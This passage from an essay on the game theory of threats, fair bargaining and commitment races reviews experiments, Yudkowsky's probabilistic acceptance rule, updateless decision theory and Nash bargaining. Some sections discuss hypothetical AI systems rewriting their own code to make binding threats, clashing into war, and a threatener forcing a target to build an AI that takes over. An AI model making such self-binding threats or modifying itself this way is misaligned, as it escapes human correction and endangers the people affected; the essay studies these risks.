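As punishing became more expensive, second players did it less often and first players grabbed more often, as we would expect if first players foresaw how second players would respond. But the payoffs from sharing also changed. When punishing cost $1, sharing gave the players $9 and $11, while at $5 it gave them $5 and $15. Some first players may have shared when punishing cost less because the split was nearly equal, not because they feared punishment.

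The effect of messages is easier to interpret. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a short message. Across all versions of the game, first players shared 58 percent of the time in these sessions and 41 percent in the others. Since the payoffs were the same, the chance to communicate probably caused the difference. More than half of the messages were threats to punish a grab, and first players who received a threat said they now thought punishment was more likely.

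Many of the threats were bluffs, but they were still informative. In the basic game, when first players grabbed despite a threat, second players punished them 43 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent after other messages. First players shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message.

Dufwenberg and colleagues did not assign the threats at random, so the threats may not have caused all of this difference. Participants who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment, and they might have punished more often even if they had sent no message.

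Earlier experiments with the Ultimatum Game support the same conclusion. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Croson and colleagues in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones. But in a different bargaining experiment, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) found that only one of five participants who had the chance to carry out a threat did so.

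These experiments are the clearest evidence that people demand less when they expect costly resistance. But punishing cost the second players in the Virginia Tech game at most $5, and when it cost that much and they could not send messages, they punished only 8 percent of grabs. Their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a company would accept ruin, or a government the death of a hostage, to make later threats less likely.

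## Yielding rarely enough that threats do not pay

A target can give in to some threats and still keep threats unprofitable. In the Virginia Tech experiment, second players left about a third of grabs unpunished when punishing cost them the least, yet grabbing was still unprofitable. If someone threatens it anyway, a target that sometimes gives in also suffers less than one that always refuses.

The idea comes from bargaining, where flat refusal can also fail when the two sides disagree slightly about what is fair. Suppose the responder in the Ultimatum Game thinks 5 out of 10 is fair and refuses anything less. A proposer who honestly thinks the responder's fair share is 4.99 will offer 4.99, and both will get nothing. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that the responder can't solve this by always accepting a little less than 5, because a proposer who predicted this would always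 offer a little less.

### A rule for unfair offers

Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the proposer keeps *x*, where *x* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*x*. The proposer then expects slightly less than *x* × 5/*x* = 5, the amount it would get from a fair offer. Yudkowsky gives the example of (5/*x*)^1.01, which makes the proposer's expected gain fall slowly as its demand rises. An offer of 4.99 has a 99.8 percent chance of acceptance, so a trivial disagreement rarely prevents a deal.

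The table shows the results for larger disagreements. The last column gives the loss under a simpler rule, which is to accept any offer with a probability equal to the fraction offered. An offer of 4 out of 10, for example, has a 40 percent chance of being accepted.

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain | Average value lost | Average value lost under the simpler rule |
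|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 | 6 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 | 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 | 8 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 | 9 |

The simpler rule also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, since the proposer expects 2.5 from keeping 5, 2.4 from keeping 6 and only 0.9 from keeping 9. But it wastes much more than it needs to, and it rejects even a fair offer half the time. Yudkowsky's rule accepts almost as often as a responder can without rewarding unfair offers. It still causes some waste. Yudkowsky proposed it in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste and also give the parties no reason to lie about what they want.

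A proposer can protect itself in the same way. If it faces a robot whose code rejects anything below 9, it can offer 9 at most 55 percent of the time. The robot then gets at most 4.95 on average, so nobody gains by building one. Yudkowsky applies this only to robots that somebody designed, since a farmer should not turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

People punish low offers more harshly than the rule requires. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 5 out of 10 in 96 percent of cases, 4 in 79 percent, 3 in 45 percent and 2 in 27 percent. A proposer who offered 3 and kept 7 could expect only 3.15 on average. The extra harshness may be sensible if some responders are "doves" who accept low offers too readily. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer an average of 4.90, but doves accept it with probability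 0.9, which gives the proposer 6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 pays better than offering 5, and the other responders have to be stricter to remove that advantage.

The rule takes the fair share as given. Choosing by policy does not determine what is fair, because an updateless responder facing a proposer that follows CDT would do best to reject every offer below 9, since the proposer would predict this and offer 9. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived the rule from a decision theory, and presented it as an informal guess about how two such agents might settle.

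### From unfair offers to threats

The same reasoning tells a target how often it can give in to a threat. Let *g* be the threatener's gain if the target yields, *c* the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, and *y* the probability that the target yields. By making the threat, the threatener expects

*yg* − (1 − *y*)*c*.

Without the threat it gets 0. The threat is therefore a losing bet whenever

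*y* < *c*/(*g* + *c*).

In the letter game, *g* is 60 and *c* is 20, so the target should yield with probability below 20/80 = 0.25. At 0.24, the threatener loses an average of 0.8 per letter. If a threatener writes anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the target, the target loses an average of 0.24 × 60 + 0.76 × 100 = 90.4, compared with 100 if it always refused.

The saving is small because this threatener loses little from a refusal compared with what it could gain. The saving is much larger in Chicken. A driver who has thrown out the steering wheel gains 10 if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash, so the second driver can swerve with any probability below 100/110, or about 0.91, and the first will still lose on average. By swerving 90 percent of the time, the second driver loses 19 on average, instead of the 100 it would lose by never swerving. The first driver loses 1 on average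 and would have done better to keep the steering wheel.

The formula does not include the harm to the target. If the harm in the letter game rose from 100 to 10,000, the target would still have to refuse more than three-quarters of the letters to make threats unprofitable. If it yielded with probability 0.24, it would lose about 7,600 per letter on average. The rule helps most when carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the threatener.

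The formula also changes if the threatener pays its costs before the target answers. The limit is then those costs divided by the gain, which gives the earlier break-even figure of about 7 percent for ransomware gangs.

A target that doesn't know *g* and *c* should assume the highest plausible gain and the lowest plausible cost. If *g* could be as high as 100 and *c* as low as 10, it should yield less than 9 percent of the time. If it knows nothing about either, only never yielding is sure to be strict enough. The target also needs some reason to think that it faces a threat, since refusing won't deter a landlord who has other tenants waiting.

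The behaviour of other targets matters too, as it did with the doves. If the threatener can't tell its targets apart and 10 percent of them always yield, the other 90 percent have to yield less than about 17 percent of the time to keep the overall rate below 25 percent. If more than a quarter always yield, the others can't deter the threatener even by always refusing.

### Descending offers

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an earlier proposal that doesn't use randomness. In its example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They would get 12 each if both always cooperated and 8 each if both always defected. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, but the second thinks it should get 13 and the first should get 11.

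If the first agent accepted 11 while the second got 13, it would reward others for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second agent, because the second agent would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The second agent can also accept this outcome, because the first would have done better by taking the 11 it was offered.

In the full procedure, each agent lists outcomes in order, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both agents. They settle on the best outcome that both can accept, and if there is none, they do not cooperate. Suppose agent A thinks a payoff of 100 each is fair, while agent B thinks A should get 94 and B should get 106. Each step down a list lowers its maker's payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1.

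| Step | A's list: A gets, B gets | B's list: A gets, B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 94, 106 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 93, 104 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 92, 102 |
| 3 | 94, 97 | 91, 100 |
| 4 | 92, 96 | 90, 98 |
| 5 | 90, 95 | 89, 96 |
| 6 | 88, 94 | 88, 94 |

The lists meet where A gets 88 and B gets 94. If B had shared A's idea of fairness, B would have got 100. If B had started by claiming 112 and leaving A 88, the lists would have met where A got 76 and B got 88. So each extra 6 that B claims reduces B's payoff by 6.

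In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, which here means 94 for A and 100 for B. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's procedure, and neither can raise its own payoff by claiming more. But claiming more no longer lowers its payoff either, so an agent with even a slight wish to hurt the other could do so without losing anything. Yudkowsky replied that if even a few agents gave in to skewed claims, everyone would have a reason to make them, and two agents making such claims would waste a great deal when they met. The steps therefore have to reduce an exaggerator's payoff by more than it could gain from the few who give in.

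*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version in which each agent has a "fair set" of outcomes where it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, an agent must have some response that it would count as fair, and these responses must vary continuously with the others' actions. Under a precise form of this condition, at least one outcome is in every agent's fair set. In one example, two players would get 1 each by cooperating fully and 0 each by defecting. Each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, so it caps the other's payoff at 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each.

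An agent might still decline to use the procedure. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an aggressive bargainer may expect its opponent to back down out of fear of conflict. Once the procedure removes the risk of a damaging conflict, the opponent can safely ask for more, so the aggressive bargainer opts out. The opponent could promise to ask for no more than it would have without the procedure, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a negotiation that never took place.

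Later work looks for fallbacks that give neither side a reason to opt out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that read one another and can renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both receive their own lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes.

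### Repeated offers and new information

The acceptance rule assumes a single offer. If the proposer can try again after a rejection and the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can ask to keep 9, then 8, and so on down to 5. The proposer never ends up with less than a fair share and often gets more.

Insisting on a fair offer after the first rejection does not fix this. A proposer that tries to keep 9 and then offers an equal split expects 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5, or about 7.2, leaving the responder 2.8. A responder that will accept a fair offer later has to reject every earlier unfair offer, and can accept an unfair offer with some probability only when it knows that offer is final.

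A buyer who rejects a seller's price might have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as finding that the alternatives are worse than expected. A seller that refuses to reopen talks loses a good sale, but one that always reopens them encourages buyers to make up bad news about their alternatives. The seller can safely reopen talks if it can check the news and the buyer could not have arranged it. Often it can't check, and nobody has proposed a general strategy that allows every honest second offer without rewarding dishonest ones.

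### Mistakes about payoffs

A target that misjudges the threatener's payoffs may make threats profitable. Suppose the target in the letter game thinks the threatener loses 20 by carrying out the threat, when the true loss is 10, and so yields 24 percent of the time. Each letter is then worth 0.24 × 60 − 0.76 × 10 = 6.8 to the threatener, which will keep writing. If the target makes the opposite mistake and yields 14 percent of the time when it could have yielded 24 percent, it loses an extra 4 on average for each letter that arrives. Yielding too rarely is therefore safer than yielding too often, particularly because a threatener can gain by exaggerating how much it would lose if the target refused.

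The other side's alternatives also affect these calculations. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller responds to an unfair price by selling the buyer only half as many paperclips. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the other half next door on the same terms.

Even with correct payoffs, the rule may not deter an opponent that is too optimistic. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using Yudkowsky's rule in practice, argues that a known chance of acceptance encourages overoptimistic people to make low offers and hope to get lucky. With a fixed minimum, offers below it have no chance of acceptance. The rule also cannot influence an opponent that settled on its demand before hearing of the rule.

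### Changing one's idea of fairness

If two agents disagree about what is fair and never revise their views, they will lose something every time they deal with each other. The loss may be small when they are dividing 10 units, but in a complicated negotiation their views could differ so much that the rule does little better than flat refusal. Yet an agent that lowers its idea of a fair share whenever others reject its claims gives them a reason to keep doing so.

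An agent can avoid this by changing its mind only for reasons that don't depend on how stubborn the other side is. Suppose two people produce 12 units together, and the second thinks 6 each is fair. They then find that the first spent 3 units of effort and the second only 1. If each gets back what they put in and they split the remaining 8 equally, the first gets 7 and the second gets 5. The second person can accept this correction without encouraging false claims, as long as the effort is easy to check.

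### Checking the dice

If a target privately rolls a die to decide whether to yield, it can yield whenever it likes and claim that the roll required it. A threatener that suspects this will ignore the announced probability of yielding.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100 percent after the highest, 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent if put on a performance improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and thought it unnecessary to check. A commenter warned that in most workplaces the scheme would permanently damage trust.

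Less trusting parties can make the random choice verifiable afterwards by using cryptographic coin flipping or a public source of randomness (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*). For example, a threatener and its target could each choose a number from 0 to 99 and publish a coded version that hides the number and prevents them from changing it. They would then reveal the numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. The target would pay if the result was below 24. Neither side could steer the result as long as the other chose at random. If the threatener refused to take part, the target could use the first public lottery draw after the letter arrived.

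The target can still ignore a verifiable draw, so the dispute about whether refusal is rational applies here too. A target following CDT would ignore the draw and pay, unless a contract or its reputation gave it a strong enough reason to honour the result. Philosophers have also struggled to explain why an agent should ever let chance decide. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications and concludes that it is hard to make sense of the practice without accepting some difficult consequences.

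## What happens when both sides commit first

A policy of refusing, or of yielding only rarely, protects a target if threateners predict the policy and adapt to it. But a threatener would like its targets to do the adapting. The symmetry objection is that the target's reason for ignoring the threatener's commitment is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's:

1. A target does better if threateners respond to its policy than if it responds to theirs.
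2. It should therefore settle on refusing, whatever threateners have committed to.
3. A threatener does better if targets respond to its policy than if it responds to theirs.
4. It should therefore settle on threatening, whatever targets have committed to.
5. If both sides reason this way, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out.

When both sides commit first in the letter game, the threatener gets −20 and the target gets −100, the worst result for both. Parfit hints at this problem in his story of the bomber and the threat-ignorer, where he remarks in passing that the bomber had foolishly not threatened to ignore the other's change of disposition.

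The table shows what each side gets, with the threatener's payoff first, if each knows the other's policy. A selective threatener writes only to targets that would pay it, while an unconditional one writes to everyone and always carries out its threat. A target that adapts refuses selective threateners and pays unconditional ones.

| | Target pays everyone | Target adapts | Target refuses everyone |
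|---|---|---|---|
| Selective threatener | +60, −60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Unconditional threatener | +60, −60 | +60, −60 | −20, −100 |

A threatener gains from being unconditional only against targets that adapt. A target that refuses an already unconditional threatener ends up 40 worse off than if it had paid, so refusing everyone helps the target only if it stops threateners from becoming unconditional.

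Suppose a threatener knows that its target either adapts or refuses everyone. The threatener does better to threaten unconditionally if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 75 percent. The target does better to refuse everyone if it thinks this has more than a 40 percent chance of keeping the threatener away. Both conditions can easily hold at once. For example, if each side thinks it has an even chance of making the other give way, both stand firm and the threat goes ahead.

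### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Kokotajlo expects such races among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. These agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats themselves, because they treat a threat as a fact about the world and do whatever then has the best expected consequences. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns anything that would make it give in.

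"Before" here refers to which agent's decision takes the other's into account, not to clock time. Suppose a target works out on Monday that a threatener will bind itself on Friday, and decides to pay. On Friday, the threatener binds itself without having studied the target. The target decided four days earlier, but the threatener still committed first in this sense, because the target already knew about the threatener's commitment when it decided. The human who wrote 9 in Soares and Fallenstein's number game beat a better predictor in the same way.

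This makes it risky even to think about other agents, because an agent might discover a commitment that it would then yield to. So it has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or let it grow. Both gain by waiting, but each wants to claim the money just before the other does. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that does it too soon may bind itself to many mistakes. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

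In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AI systems want only to defend themselves. After thinking briefly about game theory, each alters itself to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

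The two standards can clash. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and one can use all 10 but the other can use only 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each agent has adopted the standard that favours it, they demand 11.67 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

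Ruinous threats and fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI systems, because people find it hard to make binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things could have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit just by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less need for a good reputation.

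### Two drivers who don't look

In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who might throw out the steering wheel. If the opponent knows that the driver can't see the wheel go, the opponent gains nothing by throwing it out. Kokotajlo answers that the blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because it binds the driver to act on earlier beliefs. If both drivers wear one, neither can respond to the other.

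DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless agents are in much the same position. Each avoids basing its choice on the other's demand, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position. Each therefore relies on its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. With the payoffs given earlier for Chicken, if a driver's prior gives probability *p* to the other driver swerving, its expected payoffs are

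going straight: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

swerving: −10(1 − *p*)

Going straight is better whenever *p* is above 0.9. If both drivers have a prior of 0.95, each expects an average of 4.5 from going straight and −0.5 from swerving, so both go straight and get −100. Their choice was the best one ex ante (before they knew the relevant facts) but disastrous ex post (once they knew them).

A prior of 0.95 can be reasonable. If 19 drivers in 20 swerve, those who go straight average 4.5 and crash only once in 20 meetings. But others then have a reason to copy them, and going straight is no longer better than swerving once one driver in ten does it. At that point, one meeting in 100 ends in a crash.

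The two drivers crash only if each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Suppose each follows FDT and thinks there is a probability *b* that the other's choice will match its own because they share a decision procedure. If the choices are not linked this way, it expects the other to swerve with probability 0.95. Going straight is better only if *b* is below about 4.8 percent, so both swerve even if they only slightly suspect that they reason alike. The same link could slow the race to commit without thinking, because an agent that decides to stop thinking early may in effect be deciding this for its opponent too. The link helps less in the letter game, where the two sides have different roles.

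### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under his rule for unfair offers, a proposer gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, however early it commits to the demand. He also distrusts any argument that the agent with less computing power should win.

Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone else who worked on it seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even one as informal as the first description of UDT1.1. Dai thought agents might just try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or might mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky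 agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's view. By his definition, the agents that race to commit first choose purely by consequences, which excludes an agent that turns down a profitable offer because it is unfair. But he was not confident that people would build such AI systems. The standard accounts of rationality, such as CDT, EDT and Nash equilibrium, all describe agents that race. A system might also start with one of these and get caught in a race before it could adopt anything better.

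Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a firm rule against letting others exploit it. DiGiovanni objected that would-be exploiters could adopt the opposite rule, since they too would lose bargaining power by compromising. Kokotajlo answered that exploiters must benefit by definition, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, although some may still harm it. DiGiovanni accepted this but considered it almost trivially true. The harm would come from a commitment that looked worthwhile beforehand, so it would not show that the would-be exploiter had been stupid. DiGiovanni expects such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably take the risk only if it had extreme values and little to lose.

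Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless theories, argued that just as Yudkowsky's acceptance rule penalizes unfair proposers, a proposer could penalize responders whose idea of fairness differs from its own. If it deals only with responders who consider 4 out of 10 a fair share for themselves, a responder gets 4 by holding that view and nothing by insisting on 5. Each side's policy would work against an opponent that adapts, but if neither adapts, both get nothing.

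Yudkowsky replied that capable agents would not play a game in which whoever reasons one level further gets $9 out of $10. If an opponent tried, he would refuse every offer below $9, so extra sophistication would not help the opponent. Soto answered that the agent that refuses loses money too. The belief that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is also a view about fairness, and other capable agents may not share it. An agent that expects most others to simulate it and adapt has a reason to be stubborn.

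### Which information to act on

Soto traces the problem to a trade-off in how much an agent should let what it learns affect its actions. Suppose a driver thinks the other driver will either predict its policy and adapt to it, or go straight regardless. If the first driver's policy is to look and swerve when necessary, the other goes straight in both cases and the first driver gets −10. If its policy is to go straight whatever it sees, it gets 10 against an opponent that adapts and −100 against one that does not. It should therefore ignore what it sees if it thinks the other driver is more than about 82 percent likely to adapt, and otherwise look and respond.

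Soto argues that no rule can settle, independently of an agent's beliefs, which information the agent should use. If the agent learned everything and then decided what to use, its decision would depend on what it had learned, and others could take advantage of this.

Yudkowsky disputed this picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. He argued that an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it needs to stay ignorant only if someone would punish it for learning something, and anyone who did so would be worse off for it. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but each agent's prior determines which information its actions should depend on, so agents with different priors can adopt conflicting policies.

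Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. In Soto's analogy, a program that improves at the board game Go becomes more likely to beat a human, but not more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more than their share. Their ability to coordinate could still improve faster, and Soto gives no strong reason to expect otherwise.

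### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would not need to hurry. An agent can think as long as it likes if it commits before it simulates the other side. It should then commit to a share close to what the other side will probably consider fair, and to a punishment that grows with the disagreement.

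For example, each side might demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percent of the pie for every percentage point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Starting from an equal split, each ends up with 47 percent, so only 6 percent of the pie is wasted. Larger demands waste much more. Under the same rule, if both demanded 60 percent, each would end up with 20 percent, and if both demanded two-thirds, neither would get anything.

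The essay's author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. Some opponents might be like rocks with ultimatums written on them, in that no policy can influence them. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield only to opponents that became rocks without knowing about the exception. Since these opponents could not have been responding to it, adding it would not create any more of them. The agent would avoid a pointless fight, but an opponent that turned itself into a rock without thinking ahead would then win, which could bring the race back.

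A commenter replied that a refusal is aimed at whoever decided to create the rock, not at the rock. If rocks are often made by agents that want an unfair share, others will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks. This deters agents from making rocks only if those agents take likely refusals into account. The essay's author thought this might be a better explanation of why races end fairly, but was less certain that they do.

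### Open-minded updatelessness

Some commitments fail because the agent never considered an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of something new. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the beginning, given everything it is now aware of, and follows whichever policy still available is best under that prior. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent still judges its policy from the starting point.

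Their example is a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a perfect predictor that moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve. If she thinks she should have given that possibility more than a one-in-ten chance from the start, she now swerves.

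A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors, knowing that she will then swerve. She could prevent this by refusing to change her plan whenever a change would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into a predictor that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both unexploitable and best ex ante. They favour the policy that is best ex ante, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

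Open-mindedness could help Kokotajlo's two AI systems if one of them had never considered the other's idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants this but points out that open-mindedness does not remove the incentive to avoid basing one's demand on the other side's. The two drivers with priors of 0.95 have each considered the possibility that the other will go straight and judged it unlikely, so neither is unaware of it.

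*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason to revise priors. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance to a world of lizards that reward agents for having a policy of updating. The agent may then refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging on Earth because refusing fits the policy the lizards reward, even after years of evidence that it lives on Earth. A target that never revised its prior might likewise let threateners it had long known not to exist determine its reply to a real letter. Demski concludes that agents need some compromise between updating and not updating.

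Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a concrete method. It splits the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent updates on what it has observed and acts accordingly. Otherwise, it adopts the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. Demski's example is an AI that is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows. Under each hypothesis, what the AI would make if the other were true also counts. An AI using ordinary UDT may make only rainbows because they are easier to produce, even after learning that people value puppies. The bargaining method prevents this because every hypothesis must do at least as well as it would under the fallback.

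The method is meant to handle one agent's uncertainty, not conflicts between agents. A driver who used it to decide how to treat an opponent who might or might not adapt would probably give way. If the opponent goes straight regardless, any chance of not swerving is worse than the fallback, so no tougher policy could be acceptable under both hypotheses. The driver would avoid a crash, but an opponent who predicted this could go straight. Demski notes a related limit: if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite ways, no policy can be an improvement under both, so the method cannot choose between the fallback and policies that would be better under all the other hypotheses.

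### Updating on thought but not on observation

Another compromise is for an agent to accept what it works out by thinking, while staying updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, so a race would not push it into a hasty commitment. Such a target could still refuse a letter, because the letter is something it observes.

But if the agent deduced from a threatener's code that the threatener was certain to bind itself, it would treat this as settled and pay. Threateners that don't follow the same rule could exploit this, so an agent could safely adopt the rule only if it expected others to adopt it too. It may also be hard to separate thought from observation, because a target could learn what a threatener's program does either by working it out or by running the program and reading the result. Supporters of the compromise accept that it gives up some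 possible gains to make thinking safe.

### Commitments with a delay

Clashes also happen because agents take time to discover what others have committed to. Suppose two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each needs a day to check what the other has done. Both may make their demands final before either learns of the other's.

One remedy is a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, in which every commitment stays provisional for a fixed period. Before that period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The decision may depend on other commitments, but only those that become final earlier.

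Suppose Alice registers a commitment to go straight in Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing hers. Bob can then submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment." Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves and they don't crash. The extra time may also let them find a better deal. If Bob would lose 20 by swerving into a hedge, he could offer to stop, admit defeat and pay Alice 1 if she stops too. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20. This deal requires a further rule that lets Alice's earlier decision depend on Bob's later offer.

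The delay prevents accidental clashes, but it still rewards whoever registers first. A threatener that registers its threat before the target registers a refusal can expect payment. Even if Bob registers second, he could stand firm to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The system works only if agents can't easily commit elsewhere, and they might bypass it by paying a trusted intermediary to submit a sealed decision that they have already announced. The system does not help agents that act on predictions of each other without using a shared system.

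### What makes a clash more or less likely

The more a threatener would lose by carrying out its threat, the more confident of success it must be before committing. If it would lose 600 instead of 20 in the letter game, committing unconditionally would be better for it only if it thought the chance of refusal was below about 9 percent, instead of 75 percent. Clashes should therefore be rarer when carrying out the threat would ruin both sides than when the threatener can do harm at little loss to itself.

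The mix of other agents matters too. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them and because evolution tends to favour symmetric ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo adds that bullying wastes resources if many other agents have defences against it, and may lead them to unite against the bully. Agents shaped by evolution or training are likely to start with some of these defences. Societies can also suppress exploitation, as most governments do with kidnapping.

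Dai is less reassured by the human record. People and governments often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do the same. The consequences could also be worse than in human societies, where exploiters usually need to keep their victims alive and not too unhappy. A threatener could demand that a technologically advanced target build an AI loyal to the threatener and let that AI take over.

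DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all settle on the same way of bargaining. Well-informed people still disagree about what counts as success in the basic problems of decision theory, and AI systems may face high-stakes negotiations before they are very good at bargaining. DiGiovanni would mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems, and focus for now on safeguards that make a clash less harmful, such as safe Pareto improvements.

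## Dividing gains so that the power to harm earns nothing

Two sides that accept the same rule for dividing gains have no reason to race, because the rule settles what each of them gets. Game theorists have proposed such rules since 1950, but the best-known ones give more to whichever side could do more harm. A target that followed one of those would give a larger share to a threatener just for being able to hurt it.

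### How the disagreement point rewards threats

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain from a deal but want different terms. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Nash assumed that they would not settle for a deal if another were better for both, that people in symmetrical positions would gain equally, and that removing rejected options would not change their choice. He also assumed that the outcome would not depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility. Only the Nash bargaining solution meets these conditions. It maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. If they can pay each other money, and each values it in proportion to the amount, they make equal profits.

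Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash rule gives them 5 each. Now suppose the second side would lose 4 if they failed to agree. If the first side gets *x*, the two sides gain *x* and 14 − *x* compared with failing to agree. The Nash rule maximizes the product of these gains, so *x* is 7. The first side gets 2 more than before, only because failure has become worse for the second.

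Nash kept threats out of this first model by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations with threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain how it works when the players can pay each other. Each player first declares a threat, which it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then choose the plan with the largest joint payoff and share the gain equally. If that joint payoff is *s*, and the threats would leave the players with π₁ and π₂, the first player ends up with

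π₁ + ½(*s* − π₁ − π₂) = ½*s* + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between π₁ and π₂ matters, so a player gains by choosing a threat that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and the other player's by more than 1.

In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the largest joint payoff is 6. Without a threat, the first player would get 1 and the second 5. But the first player can also leave both with nothing, and this raises its share to 3. Backward induction would rule out the threat. In a variant where the first player could also lose 1 by carrying out the threat, its share is 2.5, which is less than 3 but still more than it would get without a threat.

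A threat can make bargaining worse for its victim than not bargaining. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), two players would get 3 each if they acted separately. One has an option that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If it uses that option as a threat, Nash's method gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5. The paper argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, so they should not measure their gains from a point that the other side chose as a threat.

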